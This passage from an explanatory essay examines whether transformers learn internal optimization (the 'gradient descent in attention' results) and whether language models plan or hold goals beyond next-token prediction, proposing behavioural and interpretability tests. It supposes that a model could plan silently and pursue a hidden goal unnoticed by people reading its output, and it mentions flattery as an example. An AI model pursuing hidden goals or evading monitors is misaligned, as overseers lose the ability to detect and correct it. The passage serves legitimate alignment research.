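*L*(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ₊₁ − Φ*s*ᵢ|².

Suppose Φ and each element of the sequence are single numbers, the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and the hidden rule is to double. Gradient descent starts from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The first step moves Φ to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction for the next number is 4 × 1 = 4, when the right answer is 8. A second step would move Φ to 1.5, giving a prediction of 6, and a third would move it to 1.75, giving 7.

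One attention layer can carry out the first step. It multiplies the present number by each earlier one, uses the products as weights on the numbers that followed, and adds up the results. Here that gives 0.1 × (4 × 1 × 2 + 4 × 2 × 4) = 4, the same prediction as before. This requires linear attention, a simplified form that does not rescale the weights to add up to one.

When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention to predict the next vector, its parameters came to match this calculation almost exactly. The layer's loss also matched that of one step of gradient descent with the best step size.

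The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. In standard transformers with seven attention layers, the first layer joined neighbouring vectors into pairs, as the theory requires. Probes could read the next vector more accurately from later layers and when the network had seen more of the sequence. As sequences got longer, the networks' errors fell almost exactly as they would under an extended version of the algorithm, in which successive layers transform the data so that a single step lands closer to the best fit. But different algorithms can make similar errors, so this match doesn't establish how the deeper networks work.

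*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically when training leads to this result, using one layer of linear attention and sequences without noise. Training converges to one step of gradient descent if the first vector of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, but not in general. Even when it does, the layer predicts correctly only under a stricter condition, which fails when the first vector comes from a standard normal distribution.

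It is also debatable whether one step of gradient descent makes the network an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The layer computes a fixed formula without generating several candidates and comparing their scores, and nothing in it obviously represents the objective itself. Von Oswald and colleagues regard their networks as an example of mesa-optimization, but they call their setup a toy model and note that the sequences are very different from language.

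Even if these networks are optimizers, they minimise prediction error on the sequence so far, so learned optimization doesn't have to bring any aim beyond prediction. It doesn't have to involve planning either, since the networks estimate only the next vector. Conversely, the circuit that chooses "an" looks ahead to a noun without any known internal optimization, so evidence of either planning or optimization is not evidence of the other.

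Another result resembles the red doors on a small scale. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks a new kind of sequence, made of question-answer pairs unrelated to one another (*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂ and so on). The networks still treated every two neighbours as an example to learn from, even unrelated ones such as *y*₁ and *x*₂. Their answers improved with more examples, but less than they could have. Fitting all neighbouring pairs was the right objective in training but slightly wrong here, though it was still an objective about prediction.

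### Is there enough planning to speak of goals?

A more skeptical response is that current models plan too little, and too narrowly, for talk of goals to be useful. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 models plan piecemeal, with separate circuits for separate tasks. The circuits share a pattern, in which features for the planned word activate other features that adjust the text before it. But a model may learn to match articles to nouns and never learn to prepare for a rhyme, because getting articles right reduces its loss more.

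This counts against a general planner that could work out how to reach any outcome. One would expect a model with such a planner to use it for couplets as well as articles. The forgotten chess puzzles, where Leela's later layers overrode a winning line, also suggest competing mechanisms more than a single goal of winning.

However, separate circuits could serve a common goal. A person uses different skills to choose between "a" and "an" and to find a rhyme, and may use both to flatter the same reader. Whether the circuits share a goal depends on whether they get their targets from a shared source that stays the same from one text to the next. Hanna and Ameisen didn't look for such a source, and their tasks probably wouldn't have revealed it because each had one obvious answer.

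The finding also comes from models of up to 14 billion parameters, and planning increased with size. Hanna and Ameisen see this as a reason to monitor larger models, because a model that can plan without writing anything down could pursue a hidden goal unnoticed by people who read its output. Their results are therefore evidence against strong claims about the models they tested, but provide little evidence about the most capable models of 2026.

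### What would count as evidence of a further aim?

There would be more reason to think a model has a goal beyond prediction if it kept the same target across unrelated prompts, tended to find another route when the usual one was blocked, or systematically made less accurate predictions that favoured the target. Its outputs alone may not show whether it has such a goal, because a model that accurately predicts what someone with a goal would write can produce the same text as a system that has that goal.

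A model needs to represent "accountant" after a description of an accountant to predict the text that follows, so that representation is weak evidence of a goal. It would be stronger evidence if the same outcome also influenced the model's recipes, legal documents and computer code when nothing in the prompts called for it. No published study seems to have searched a base model for such an outcome.

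*Agents vs predictors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes some related behavioural tests. One is to fill a prompt with examples of the model acting badly. A system that aims to act well should still do so, whereas a predictor should infer that it is predicting a bad actor and continue the pattern. Another is to tell the model what most helpful AI systems do. This should change a predictor's behaviour more than that of a system trying to be helpful, though both may change, because what helpful systems usually do is also evidence about what helps.

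Karvonen's chess network, trained only on game records, has in effect been given the test with bad examples. It played much worse after random opening moves, although steering showed that it could have played better. It behaved like a predictor of weak players, not like a system trying to win. But the network is small and was trained only on chess, and the result concerns only one possible aim, winning.

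GPT-3 did something like finding another route to a planned word when gwern made it continue from "an" and it wrote "Indian tiger" instead of "tiger". But a good predictor should do the same even without a goal, because the description was still of a tiger. A stronger test would block the direct route to a word where the text gives the model no reason to return to it.

The taxi networks are a useful comparison because they were trained only to predict the next token. The one trained on shortest routes rarely recovered from forced turns, while the one trained on random walks usually did. Recovery therefore seems to have depended on how varied the training journeys were, rather than how purposeful they were.

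Most direct tests on language models have used tuned ones. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in only 3.8 per cent of trials in which steering pushed it off topic. Smaller models did so in under 1 per cent. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied do not reliably keep to a step when something obstructs it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that kept to its goal when irrelevant features of its surroundings changed, but patching its activations did not reliably change its behaviour, so it remains unclear which internal states were responsible.

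A goal that conflicted with accurate prediction should sometimes make a model's predictions worse by biasing them toward that goal. If a model favoured "accountant" so much that it gave "an" a probability of 0.9 where 0.7 was correct, its average loss at that word would rise by 0.15 nats. Training on human text would tend to reduce such a bias, so one that survived would be some evidence of a competing goal.

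A systematic error does not by itself show that a model has a goal. Small models give "a" too much probability and "an" too little because they can't identify the coming noun well enough, and the error shrinks as models grow. An error that stayed the same or grew as models became more capable would be stronger evidence of a goal, especially if the model's hidden states contained the information needed to correct it.

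In base models, researchers have mainly tested for one possible goal, making later text easier to predict. Entropy rises as base models write longer texts, which is evidence against a strong tendency to pursue that goal. The rise is not evidence for or against other goals, such as promoting an opinion, because those need not make text more predictable.

*Predicting vs. Acting* reports that tuned models predict text less accurately than base models, even on dialogue and instructions like those used in tuning. Further training on the test material did not close the gap. A base version of Llama 2 also had no counterpart to the anchor spans that tuned models repeat across answers. These results show that tuned models no longer simply predict human text. They don't show that the models have a goal, because tuning rewarded particular kinds of answer, and a model can learn to produce those without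 representing any outcome beyond them.

The most convincing evidence would connect all three effects to one internal representation. Researchers would need to find that representation in texts with nothing else in common, then show that removing it stops the rerouting and restores the lost accuracy. A hidden goal may not produce any single revealing word, so Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting the search from a broader choice, such as the model's decision to make a particular suggestion, and tracing its causes back through the network. They say this is technically possible but researchers have rarely tried it.
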